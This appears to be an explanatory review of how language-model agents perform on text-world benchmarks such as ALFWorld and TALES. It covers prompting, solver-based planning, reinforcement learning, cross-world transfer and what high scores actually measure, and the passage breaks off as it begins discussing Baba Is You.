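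The researchers did vary the amount of reasoning on single questions unrelated to agents. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%. Cutting the reasoning off after 128 tokens lowered DiffusionGemma's accuracy from 69.7% to 56.3%. It did about as badly when they put it in reasoning mode but allowed no reasoning, so the drop probably came from the interruption and not from what the model had written.

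Training can partly make up for the lack of written reasoning. Microsoft-Decision-1, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to make decisions without writing text, succeeded about twice as often as the original in complete environments. On ALFWorld itself, Micheli and Fleuret's small trained model outscored ReAct without writing any thoughts. Where the task types and commands are the same every time, a model can learn the routine in advance. For a model without that training, *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) uses an ALFWorld prompt that lets the agent choose at each turn whether to write a thought and advises it to do so only when necessary. This compromise is close to ReAct's original sparse thoughts.

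## What does a near-perfect ALFWorld score measure?

A near-perfect ALFWorld score shows that an agent can find household objects and carry out six short routines under rules that never change. It is weaker evidence of planning ability than it looks, because very different agents have reached it. ReAct's score rose from 54% with GPT-3.5 to 98.5% with GPT-5.1. A small model trained on solved games had reached 95% by 2021, and in 2023 a planning program that knew the rules reached 96% while guessing at random where objects were. The best agents now differ by only a few games, so their step counts and costs are more informative than their success rates.

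### ReAct from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1

The best ReAct prompts of 2022 solved 71% of the 134 unseen tasks. These are some later results:

| Model | ReAct success rate | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | Two of the same task type |
| GPT-4o | 83% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | Not stated |

The GPT-3.5 result comes from *Dynamic Planning with a LLM* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2023), which kept ReAct's matched exemplars but adapted the prompts to a chat format. The paper attributes the low score to the model's conversational style, which made it less likely to write valid commands.

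The other two results come from *MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026), which doesn't mention exemplars and refers readers to its code release for the prompts. *MemPlan* also reprints the 54% result and labels the model GPT-4o, but the scores for all six task types match those of Dagan and colleagues, so this is almost certainly the GPT-3.5 run.

The rise from 54% to 83% therefore reflects both a better model and a different setup. The rise from 83% to 98.5% is better evidence of progress, because both models played the same games under the same protocol. Each had up to 150 steps per game, three times the limit in some other studies. The higher limit probably made little difference to GPT-5.1, which needed 11 steps on average.

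### How precise are these scores?

If we treat the 134 games as a random sample of similar games, the usual 95% margin of error for a success rate $p$ is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the 71% result, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.71 \times 0.29 / 134} \approx 0.077$, or about eight percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 79%.

A score of 98.5% means 132 successes and two failures. The simple formula for a confidence interval is unreliable this close to 100%, and here it gives an upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better when failures are rare, gives a range of about 94.7% to 99.6%.

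Song and Hoehndorf's agent, MemPlan, solved all 134 games, but an agent that fails on 2.2% of such games would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. The result also doesn't establish that MemPlan succeeds more often than ReAct with GPT-5.1, because their outcomes differed on only two games. If each of those games was equally likely to favor either agent, the same agent would win both half the time.

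### Planning failures and interface failures

An agent can fail because it chooses the wrong action or because the game can't interpret its command, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

*Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* has the clearest case of the second kind. ReAct solved 61% of tasks with Qwen3-235B, but it got no usable score with DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash because both models kept writing malformed commands. The study's own agent, GiG (Graph-in-Graph), solved 97% with DeepSeek-R1 and 91% with Gemini, so both models could evidently plan these tasks.

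GiG gives the model a graph of which objects are where, updated after every observation, instead of a growing transcript. A second graph records the agent's past situations, so the harness can warn the model when it keeps returning to them. The prompt also lists the valid actions. GiG can also look one step ahead or retrieve past solutions, but it used neither in ALFWorld, where the agent can't see an action's result in advance and past solutions don't help much in finding objects.

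With Qwen3-235B, GiG solved 97% of tasks and ReAct solved 61%. ReAct solved 23 of 24 pick-and-place tasks but only 8 of 21 cooling tasks, while GiG solved all 21. Cooling adds little more than a trip to the fridge and one command, so an inability to plan seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Other failures look like bad decisions. Song and Hoehndorf report that the game rejected only 3% of the commands GPT-4o wrote with ReAct. If GPT-4o's 23 failed games all ran to the 150-step limit, they contained about two-thirds of all its commands, so loops of invalid commands could explain a few of those failures at most. In the rest, GPT-4o mostly wrote valid commands that didn't achieve the goal.

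An agent may also fail because it lacks information about the game. GPT-4o solved 21% of tasks when Song and Hoehndorf asked it only for commands. After they added a plain-English description of the actions, objects and rules, it solved 86%. A model that couldn't plan would not have improved this much from reading the description.

GPT-4o's reported ALFWorld scores vary widely. *TrajEvolve* (2026) reports 45.3%, and *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier result of 48.0%. The model scored 0% when Bhambri and colleagues used a strict command format, and 93.3% with ReflAct.

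### Handing the planning to a solver

Another approach uses a language model to interpret the task and leaves the planning to a classical solver, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Solvers are fast and reliable, but they need a complete description of the world in PDDL. An ALFWorld agent doesn't have one, because it isn't given the objects' locations.

Dagan and colleagues' agent, LLM-DP, fills the gaps with guesses:

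1. GPT-3.5 translates the task into a PDDL goal, such as a hot apple on the side table.
2. The program lists what it knows and, for each object it hasn't found, every place the object could be.
3. GPT-3.5 picks a likely place for each missing object. It does this three times to produce three possible versions of the room.
4. The solver finds a plan for each version.
5. The agent takes the shortest plan and carries out an action from it.
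6. The program updates its records. If the apple isn't on the countertop, it crosses out that location. When it learns something new, it guesses and plans again.

LLM-DP solved 128 of 134 tasks (96%). GPT-3.5 translated the goal correctly 97% of the time, so bad translations could explain about four of the six failures. Other failures happened because the guessed state of the room already met the goal, which left the solver with nothing to plan.

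The researchers then replaced the model's guesses about locations with random ones, and the success rate was still 96%. The average successful game took 15.0 steps instead of 13.2, and total tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, fell from 633,000 to 67,000.

This is probably the most useful result for interpreting a high ALFWorld score. The language model did little more than translate one sentence per game, and household knowledge saved only about two steps. An agent that knows the rules and tracks where it has looked can solve nearly every game.

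### How MemPlan chooses where to look

MemPlan also replans with a solver, but it makes guessing part of the plan. Suppose that it needs an apple. It adds an imaginary apple to the PDDL problem, at a location outside the room, along with actions for checking whether the apple is in each possible place. Checking an unlikely place costs more:

$$\text{cost} = 1 + 10 \times \max(0,\ 0.5 - \text{score})$$

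The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the text describing a place and its surroundings matches the text describing the goal and the missing object. Checking a place adds a penalty of 1 if its score is 0.5 or more, and a penalty of 4 if its score is 0.2. The solver searches for a plan with a low total penalty, so it tends to start with likely places.

The agent carries out only the first action of the plan. If it looks for the apple somewhere and doesn't find it, it rules out that place for the rest of the game, so misreading the reply could cause a failure. It then builds a new PDDL problem and plans again.

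A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, turns observations into PDDL facts and the solver's actions into commands. Song and Hoehndorf trained it on 26,600 examples from TextWorld's cooking and treasure-hunt games, none of them from ALFWorld.

In separate tests on seven TextWorld games, removing the record of ruled-out places lowered the average score from 1.00 to 0.64, and removing the imaginary objects lowered it to 0.27. Weighting every place equally left the score at 1.00 but raised the number of steps from 31 to 38. As in LLM-DP, good guesses made the agent faster but weren't necessary for success.

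### Comparing success, steps, tokens and prior knowledge

The table uses Song and Hoehndorf's figures. It includes PDDLEGO+, an agent that writes its own PDDL files and repairs them after errors. For these results, the agent had only the game's ordinary feedback to learn from.

| Agent | Success | Average steps | Tokens per game | Rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, commands only | 21% | 127.2 | 51,000 | None |
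| GPT-4o with rules | 86% | 34.7 | 98,000 | English description |
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 83% | 38.2 | 38,000 | None |
| ReAct, GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 10.9 | 20,000 | None |
| PDDLEGO+ | 92.5% | 15.5 | 14,000 | None; writes its own |
| LLM-DP | 96% | 13.2 | 4,700 | PDDL file |
| MemPlan | 100% | 6.9 | 6,900 | ALFWorld's own PDDL file |

The last column matters most for judging planning ability. MemPlan plans with the rules ALFWorld publishes for its own games, while GPT-5.1 relies on prior knowledge and its observations during the game. GPT-5.1's 98.5% is therefore better evidence of general ability than MemPlan's 100%. LLM-DP also assumes that observations are perfect and valid actions always succeed, which is true in ALFWorld's text version but not in the 3D simulator.

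The average step counts aren't directly comparable, because LLM-DP's covers only successful games, while those for ReAct and MemPlan include failures. If GPT-4o's 23 ReAct failures all reached the step limit, they added about 26 steps to its average, and its successful games averaged about 15 steps. On the same assumption, GPT-5.1's successful games averaged about nine.

Token counts understate MemPlan's advantage in running costs, because a 7-billion-parameter model usually costs much less per token to run than GPT-5.1. But they also exclude the model's training, which took about 500 GPU-hours. Someone who wanted to solve only 134 games would save little by training it.

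### Learning from failed attempts

Reflexion, a method from 2023, lets a language model learn from mistakes without retraining. After an attempt, the model writes a short lesson about what to do differently, and the lesson goes into the prompt for later attempts. Du and colleagues list scores of 42.7% for Reflexion and 31.2% for ReAct, both with Qwen2.5-7B. However, a score reached after several tries at the same game isn't directly comparable with a score from one try.

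General lessons don't always help. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026) scored agents by the total reward they earned playing each of three ALFWorld tasks repeatedly for 300 steps. Reflexion scored 11.0 to 11.3, below ReAct's 12.5 to 12.8. The researchers' own agent records specific facts, such as where an object is, and uses them to predict the results of several actions before choosing one. It averaged 19.5 to 22.9, but its margins of error were wide enough to include ReAct's score on every task.

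### Reinforcement learning

Training can bring small models close to 100%. Most recent methods build on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. Each attempt gets an advantage

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two of eight attempts succeed, the successful ones get about +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

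This treats every action in an attempt alike. A successful agent gets credit for opening three useless drawers, and a failed one loses credit for finding the apple. Newer methods try to reward the right steps:

- GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) also compares actions that different attempts took in the same situation.
- DARS, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, introduce, has another language model mark when the agent achieves or spoils a subgoal. Mistakes reduce the credit for later steps that depend on them.
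- Du and colleagues start training near the end of a solved game and gradually move the starting point back to the beginning.

The table gives success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5. It also includes MCGPO, from *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026).

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| GiGPO, 150 training steps | 86.7% | 90.8% |
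| GiGPO, 500 training steps | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| DARS, 500 training steps | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| Du and colleagues | 90.1% | 96.1% |
| MCGPO | 93.65% | 96.30% |

These studies used different training budgets and test procedures, so the table is not a ranking. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives the same warning about published ALFWorld results in general.

The comparison between GiGPO and DARS at 500 steps is fairer, because Chen and colleagues ran both with the same budget and the same 128 unseen games. For the larger model, DARS gained half a point, which is less than one game. The researchers attribute this small margin to "benchmark saturation", meaning that little was left to improve. For the smaller model, DARS gained ten points. The standard errors for DARS, 0.2 points or less, reflect only the randomness of repeated play. Each score comes from a single training run, and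 another run's score could differ by more.

A high score after training on ALFWorld is evidence that a model has learned ALFWorld. Some of this learning carries over to unfamiliar rooms, although the routines and commands there are the same. The agent in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) solved 94.0% of tasks overall and did almost as well in unseen rooms as in seen ones, while GiGPO did noticeably worse in unseen rooms.

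### Could the models have seen the games?

ALFWorld has been public since 2020, and ReAct's solved examples since 2022. Cui and colleagues think many models probably encountered such material in training. A model could learn from it the command format, the routines and the rule about carrying one object, or even where the objects are in particular test games.

Some of the results above suggest that any such exposure often didn't help much. Qwen2.5-7B solved only 14.8% of tasks before training, GPT-4o improved greatly when it read the rules, and DeepSeek-R1 couldn't write commands in the right format. This evidence is indirect and doesn't apply to GPT-5.1. We would expect a success rate of 98.5% from a model that plans well, but also from one that remembers similar games and plans moderately well.

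Moving the objects in the test games would help separate these explanations. A model that remembered their locations would need more steps in the altered games, while a model that searched sensibly would need about the same number.

### What can ALFWorld still distinguish?

The success rate still distinguishes between small models, with a ten-point gap between DARS and GiGPO. It also reflects mistakes that larger models rarely make. In paired games with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the GiGPO agent picked up the wrong object ten times and the DARS agent once.

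The test set of 134 games is too small to reliably distinguish the strongest agents. A researcher would need to test each agent on about 1,500 different games to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 98.5% and 99.5%. Replaying the same 134 games would show how consistent an agent is, but not how well it does on new ones.

Agents have more room to improve on the number of steps they take. If every object were in plain view at the first place the agent looked, a pick-and-place or lamp task would usually take four commands, a cleaning, heating or cooling task six, and a pick-two task eight. The average, weighted by the number of tasks of each type, is 5.6 commands. GPT-5.1 used about three more than that in its successful games, and MemPlan only 1.3 more. MemPlan's figure is surprisingly low for an agent that starts without knowing where anything is and often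 has to open doors and drawers.

Fewer steps can result from better guesses about where people keep things, better memory or fewer rejected commands. For LLM-DP, replacing informed guesses with random ones added about two steps without changing the success rate, so only the step count reflected the difference in search.

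## Does skill carry over between text worlds whose rules stay fixed?

Some skill carries over, but less than a high score in one world might suggest. Models that do well in one text world tend to do well in others, but there are some large exceptions. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 98% on cooking games and 28% on ALFWorld. Training a model in one world has improved its results elsewhere in some experiments but worsened them in others. The lessons agents write down from their failures sometimes help them redo the same task but seldom help with new ones.

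An agent could carry both habits and domain facts from one world to the next. A habit is a way of acting that can help almost anywhere, even when the objects and commands are all different, such as searching places in order or not repeating a command that has just failed. A domain fact, such as ALFWorld's rule that the agent can hold only one object at a time, helps only in worlds where it is true.

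### One model in five worlds

The TALES suite that Cui and colleagues assembled contains 122 games from five sources, all with fixed rules.

| | TextWorld | TextWorldExpress | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Cooking from a recipe | Fast, simple games, including Simon Says | Household chores | School science tasks | Adventures written for people |
| Games | 10 | 16 | 12 | 30 | 54 |
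| Average commands in a walkthrough | 13.7 | 33.1 | 5.8 | 41.7 | 87.2 |
| Explains why a command failed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives partial credit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent can make the goal unreachable | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The worlds also require different kinds of exploration. An ALFWorld agent must decide where to look but never has to find a route. The hardest cooking game has 12 locations. ScienceWorld's rooms have fewer connections between them, and *Zork I*, one of the Jericho games, has a much larger map with even sparser connections.

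The project's leaderboard, on Microsoft's *tale suite* page, includes some models newer than those in the original paper. These are some of its scores, as percentages of the available points, rounded to whole numbers:

| Model | TextWorld | TextWorldExpress | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium reasoning) | 100 | 92 | 88 | 93 | 16 | 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97 | 96 | 82 | 72 | 13 | 52 |
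| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 93 | 83 | 76 | 7 | 50 |
| o1 | 98 | 70 | 28 | 80 | 10 | 44 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 95 | 80 | 27 | 67 | 5 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66 | 82 | 8 | 52 | 5 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77 | 84 | 37 | 35 | 3 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 50 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 14 |

The overall score gives every game equal weight, so Jericho accounts for 44% of it. If each of the five worlds counted equally, o3 would score about 78% instead of 59%.

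These scores partly measure a general ability that helps in every game. A model that loses its place in a list of instructions, for example, will struggle in any long game. In one version of Simon Says, the agent reads a list of commands at the start and only has to repeat them in order. Cui and colleagues found that a model's score on this game correlated strongly (0.83) with its progress in the rest of the suite.

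General ability doesn't explain the exceptions, though. GPT-4.1 beat o1 by 55 points on ALFWorld, but o1 did better on TextWorld, ScienceWorld and Jericho, so testing only on ALFWorld would have given the wrong ranking for the other three. ALFWorld has only 12 games in this suite, which makes 55 points a difference of six or seven games, but each model played each game five times, so the gap is unlikely to be luck.

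A game's length is also a poor guide to its difficulty. ScienceWorld's walkthroughs are seven times as long as ALFWorld's, but 36 of the leaderboard's 40 entries scored higher on ScienceWorld, partly because it awards points for partial progress. But Cui and colleagues read the game transcripts and concluded that the models reasoned worse in ScienceWorld. A typical agent there would word a command wrongly, fail to pick up an object, and leave the room without trying again.

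Jericho was the hardest world for every model that scored above zero on ALFWorld. The best model scored 16.1%, though even an agent following a walkthrough could earn only 57% of the points within the 100-step limit. For *Zork I*, Cui and colleagues strongly suspect that some models had read transcripts of the game in training, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned *Zork* repeatedly in its reasoning. Knowing facts about the game evidently didn't give the models the habits they needed to play it well. The best agents earned less than half of the points available within the limit, and they retried actions that had already failed or circled between the same rooms.

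The newest models on the leaderboard, such as o3 and GPT-4.1, date from 2025. GPT-5.1 has since solved 98.5% of ALFWorld's unseen tasks with ReAct, so current models would probably score higher on much of the suite. We can't tell from these results how far they have closed the gap on Jericho.

### Training in one world and testing in others

A leaderboard can't show whether learning one world helps with another, because the models may have encountered all five in training. To test this directly, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning in one world at a time and then tested it in three others. One of the four worlds was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. Before this training, the model had studied solved or attempted tasks from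 the other three worlds, because otherwise it almost never succeeded in ScienceWorld.

The table gives success rates in percent.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

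Each agent improved greatly in the world it was trained in and got worse in the other three, even where the subject matter was similar. ScienceWorld is the closest of these worlds to ALFWorld, since both involve finding, carrying and heating objects, but training in ALFWorld nearly halved the success rate in ScienceWorld. Training on box-pushing puzzles lowered that rate less.

Liu and colleagues propose that worlds with longer observations and harder planning are better for training. To test the effect of longer observations, they added irrelevant text, such as a remark about the color of a wall, to some training episodes. With this text added, the WebShop-trained agent's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 17.0% to 25.8%, which is higher than the starting model's rate. The ALFWorld-trained agent's success rate in ScienceWorld rose only from 10.0% to 12.5%.

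Their claim about planning has less support. It is based on only four worlds, and average episode length, their measure of planning difficulty, is nearly the same for ALFWorld, the worst training world (42.0 steps), and Sokoban, one of the best (44.0 steps).

By contrast, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* found that training in one environment improved performance in most unfamiliar ones. The two studies used different models and environments, so each result could be right for its own conditions. Some of the losses in the Llama experiment may come from the model forgetting the solved tasks it had just studied.

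### Learning to plan from puzzles

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, obtained positive transfer to ALFWorld by changing how the agent learned. They trained three separate agents from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles out of the way to free a car. They then tested all three agents on ALFWorld and WebShop without further training.

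Ordinary reinforcement learning tells the agent only whether it won. CAST (Credit Assignment from Solver Teachers) also judges each move, using a program that can solve the puzzle from any position. Let $N(s)$ be the number of actions the solver would still need from position $s$. The credit for a move is then

$$\text{credit}(s_t, a_t) = N(s_t) - N(s_{t+1})$$

Suppose a Sokoban position is 12 moves from a solution. A move that reduces the distance to 11 earns +1, while one that increases it to 13 earns −1. A push that traps a box in a corner makes the puzzle unsolvable and earns −12. The training method shrinks extreme values like −12 and adds a small multiple of the result to the usual reward for winning.

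The comparison included the untrained model with a ReAct-style prompt and four existing reinforcement-learning methods, including GRPO and GiGPO, that used only the reward for winning. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | ALFWorld, after Sokoban | ALFWorld, after Minesweeper | ALFWorld, after Rush Hour | ALFWorld average | WebShop average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | n/a | n/a | 30.2 | 18.8 |
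| GRPO | 31.5 | 22.3 | 27.9 | 27.2 | 17.5 |
| GSPO | 34.2 | 22.0 | 40.0 | 32.1 | 17.3 |
| DAPO | 37.3 | 35.2 | 18.6 | 30.4 | 16.6 |
| GiGPO | 35.6 | 24.9 | 32.1 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| CAST | 38.4 | 33.9 | 41.4 | 37.9 | 22.7 |

CAST raised the average success rate by 7.7 points on ALFWorld and 3.9 on WebShop. The other four methods made little difference on average, and all did slightly worse than the untrained model on WebShop. Their results on ALFWorld also depended heavily on the training puzzle. DAPO, the method that CAST builds on, reached 37.3% after training on Sokoban but 18.6% after Rush Hour.

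Most of what the agents learned from the puzzles did not carry over to ALFWorld. Training on Sokoban with CAST raised the success rate by 33 points on new Sokoban puzzles but by only eight on ALFWorld. The agents' average success rate on ALFWorld, 37.9%, is also far below the 90% or more that small models reach after training on ALFWorld itself.

The gain is better evidence that the agents learned habits than that they learned facts about the test worlds, because Sokoban contains no apples, microwaves or product pages. The test also gave the agents most of the facts they needed. The ALFWorld prompt described the commands and the limit of carrying one object at a time, and the harness listed the valid commands at every turn. Practice with the format may explain part of the gain, since the puzzles and the tests both used a loop of reasoning followed by one action. It can't explain all of it,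 because agents trained with the other four methods practiced the same format and gained little or nothing.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the change with a request for a walnut-colored sofa table. The untrained model opened a listing for a brown table with no color options and bought it. The model trained on Sokoban also opened an unsuitable table first, but it went back, searched again with "walnut" in the query, and chose the walnut option before buying. They suggest that Sokoban taught it to recover from mistakes and to check requirements before an irreversible step. That would make sense, since a bad push in Sokoban can make the puzzle unsolvable, but this is one example that they selected.

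Transfer looks more reliable when the task is to predict a world rather than act in it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands. The model's prediction score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 for terminals, and by 5 to 12 points in three domains it hadn't trained on: software engineering, web search and tool calls. The experiment didn't test whether better predictions led to more completed tasks.

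### Lessons from failed attempts

An agent can also learn by keeping notes, without any change to the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied three such systems in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. ReasoningBank stores lessons in a memory, SkillOpt edits a written skill guide, and Evo-Harness updates the guidance that the harness gives the model.

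The researchers deliberately made learning hard. For each model, they picked tasks that it had failed three times in a row. The agent attempted these tasks one after another and could learn only from its failures, without being told which attempts had failed, why, or what the right solution was. On ALFWorld, it practiced on up to 200 tasks, and the researchers held out the 134 tasks in unseen rooms. They also ran a customer-service benchmark in which the agent uses tools to handle airline, retail and telecom requests, with up to 50 practice tasks and 100 held out.

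In both settings, the agents could solve some of the practice tasks on another try after updating their notes, but success on the held-out tasks improved little and in some cases fell. When the ALFWorld practice was extended to 800 tasks, Qwen3.5-27B with Evo-Harness got even worse on the held-out tasks, and Qwen3.5-4B with SkillOpt stopped improving.

The researchers present those results mainly as charts, but they give exact figures for some web tasks:

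| Held-out tasks | Model and system | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-style forum | Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Reddit-style forum | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ReasoningBank | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| Shop administration | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| WebShop (average score) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| WebShop (average score) | GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | 27.4 | 27.7 |
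| WebShop (average score) | Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 21.6 | 32.2 |

The forum test has only 27 tasks, so the drop in the first row is five tasks. Learning from failure can work, as the last row shows, but most combinations in the study improved little or got worse.

Many of the lessons that Qwen3.5-27B wrote with ReasoningBank on ALFWorld were wrong. Human annotators found that in 41% of the updates, the model had recorded as successful an action that had contributed to the failure. With Evo-Harness, GPT-5.6 Sol made this mistake in 21% of updates and Qwen3.5-27B in 30%.

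In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It checked all ten drawers in order and then found the statue on the first shelf. Instead of picking it up, the agent kept searching the shelves for the lamp until it ran out of steps. Afterwards, it wrote a note praising this method and advising future agents to search every container of one type before trying another. Searching in order is usually a good habit, but finishing one type of container first wastes steps when the object is in a different type.

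Zhao and colleagues repeated the test using only lessons that people had verified as correct, in five combinations of model, system and benchmark. The agents solved somewhat more of their practice tasks, but in four of the five combinations they did no better on held-out tasks than agents given no lessons. The researchers found that even correct lessons were tied to the particular steps and conditions of the original task.

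Learning from successes worked considerably better than learning from failures, even when the agent got feedback on why it had failed or extra turns to investigate. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the successes came from tasks the model could already solve reliably, and those may have resembled the held-out tasks more closely than the tasks it always failed. Still, a successful attempt shows the agent a complete sequence that works, so it doesn't have to guess one from its failures.

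### Can agents use good advice if they get it?

Notes could fail to help because they are bad or because the agent doesn't follow them. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, separated these possibilities with two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, on eight types of TextWorldExpress game. People wrote a rule of 15 to 38 words for each type. The models also generated rules from their own attempts at training games. The test games were new but belonged to the same eight types.

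The table shows how much each source of rules changed the success rate, compared with the ordinary prompt.

| Source of the rules | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | +5.0 | 1.9 to 9.4 |
| Learned from step-by-step records | −1.9 | −5.6 to 1.9 |
| Learned by comparing two actions from the same situation | −1.3 | −3.8 to 0.0 |
| Found by GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites and tests prompts | +1.3 | −3.1 to 5.6 |

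With the human-written rules, the models won 33 of 160 games instead of 25. This modest gain shows that the models could follow useful advice. None of the learned rules reliably improved the results. The 80-word limit on most of the learned rules can't explain the difference, because the human-written rules were very short too.

Each human rule was written for one type of game. The rules helped most with collecting coins and sorting, and made no difference to the success rate in three of the eight types. With only 20 pairs of games per type, these differences are uncertain. The experiment tested whether a rule works in new games of a familiar type, which is an easier kind of transfer than moving from puzzles to ALFWorld.

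Ray and Goyal also classified 32 of the learned rules. Only seven were specific strategies that an agent could follow and that should work in other games of the same type. Nine were too vague to affect the next action, nine were wrong about the goal or about cause and effect, five depended on details of one game, and two were malformed. The classification was done by one person who knew where the rules came from, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general pattern.

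For the coin game, Mistral wrote a rule for the agent to take the coin when the south door was open, even if no coin was in sight. The door had presumably mattered in a training game, but nothing connects it to the coin in a new one. A useful rule would have described a general habit, such as looking in every room, instead of a detail from one game.

### Habits transfer better than facts

None of these experiments measured habits and facts separately, but together their results are more consistent with habits transferring than with facts transferring. Training on puzzles with no household objects improved performance in ALFWorld, while training in ALFWorld reduced performance in ScienceWorld, even though many of the objects and actions are similar.

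A habit can also transfer because the harness enforces it. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) describes a method that discourages agents from repeating themselves. At each step, the model decides whether to explore. If it does, it lists 20 possible commands. The harness removes any the agent has already tried in the same situation, then picks from the rest, favoring commands to which the model assigns higher probability. The same settings apply in every world, and the model needs no training.

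The researchers tested four small and mid-sized open models on TALES. For all four, DORA scored higher than every other prompting method in TextWorld and ScienceWorld, but it never scored highest in Jericho. The table compares DORA with ReAct for Llama 3.1 8B. A loop means the agent gave the same command after the same observation.

| World | Loops, ReAct | Loops, DORA | Score, ReAct | Score, DORA |
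|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 656 | 185 | 22.9 | 50.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 2,466 | 1,234 | 15.9 | 16.9 |
| ALFWorld | 801 | 111 | 0.0 | 2.8 |

The habit of avoiding loops carried over to all three worlds, with loops falling by half or more in each, but its usefulness did not. In TextWorld, the score more than doubled over ReAct's, although ReAct was a weak baseline there and the best of the other prompts scored 43.1. In ALFWorld, the agent avoided 86% of the loops but won only one of 36 attempts.

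One likely reason is that variety alone doesn't reveal facts left unstated in the game, such as ALFWorld's limit of carrying one object at a time. Gurjar and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' limited reasoning, which probably matters too. But GPT-4o improved greatly in ALFWorld once its prompt described the rules, so missing facts can limit even a much stronger model.

Knowing facts about an environment doesn't guarantee success in it. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) tested agents in text games and then quizzed them about the environment. As the tasks got harder, the success rate fell while the quiz scores stayed fairly stable. The researchers concluded that the agents didn't understand the environment more fully mainly because they rarely explored beyond what the task required.

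## What happens when the agent must rewrite the rules?

In every text world discussed so far, an agent can learn what a command does and rely on it until the game ends. In *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game from 2019, the agent has to change what objects do, and often what counts as winning. Language models were bad at this in 2024 and 2025. By July 2026, the best ones solved nearly all of the game's early levels, though a person playing for the first time was at least four times faster. The tests also changed, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

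### Words that the player can push

In *Baba Is You*, the player moves an animal called Baba around a grid. The grid contains objects, such as walls and flags, and tiles with words on them. Three tiles in a row that spell "wall is stop" make the walls solid. If the player pushes one of those tiles out of line, the walls stay on the board but Baba can walk through them. "Flag is win" makes the flag the goal, and "rock is you" gives the player control of the rocks.

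*Baba Is AI* (Cloos, Jens and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on a simplified version of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. This version has five kinds of object (baba, wall, key, door and ball) and three properties (you, stop and win). A rule is active only when its three tiles form a horizontal row.

In their main example, a solid wall divides the room. The tiles "is" and "win" are next to each other with no noun in front of them, so the player has no way to win yet. Loose "door" and "ball" tiles are also on the board. Cloos and colleagues write the solution as

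`break[wall is stop], make[door is win], goto[door]`

| Stage | Active rules | Can Baba cross the wall? | Can the player win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | baba is you, wall is stop | No | No |
| After breaking "wall is stop" | baba is you | Yes | No |
| After making "door is win" | baba is you, door is win | Yes | Yes, by reaching the door |

Only the last step resembles an ALFWorld task. An agent that treated the wall and the missing goal as fixed would have nothing useful to do.

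### How this differs formally from ALFWorld

We can write ALFWorld's fixed rules as a function $T$ that turns the current state $s_t$ and the agent's command $a_t$ into the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

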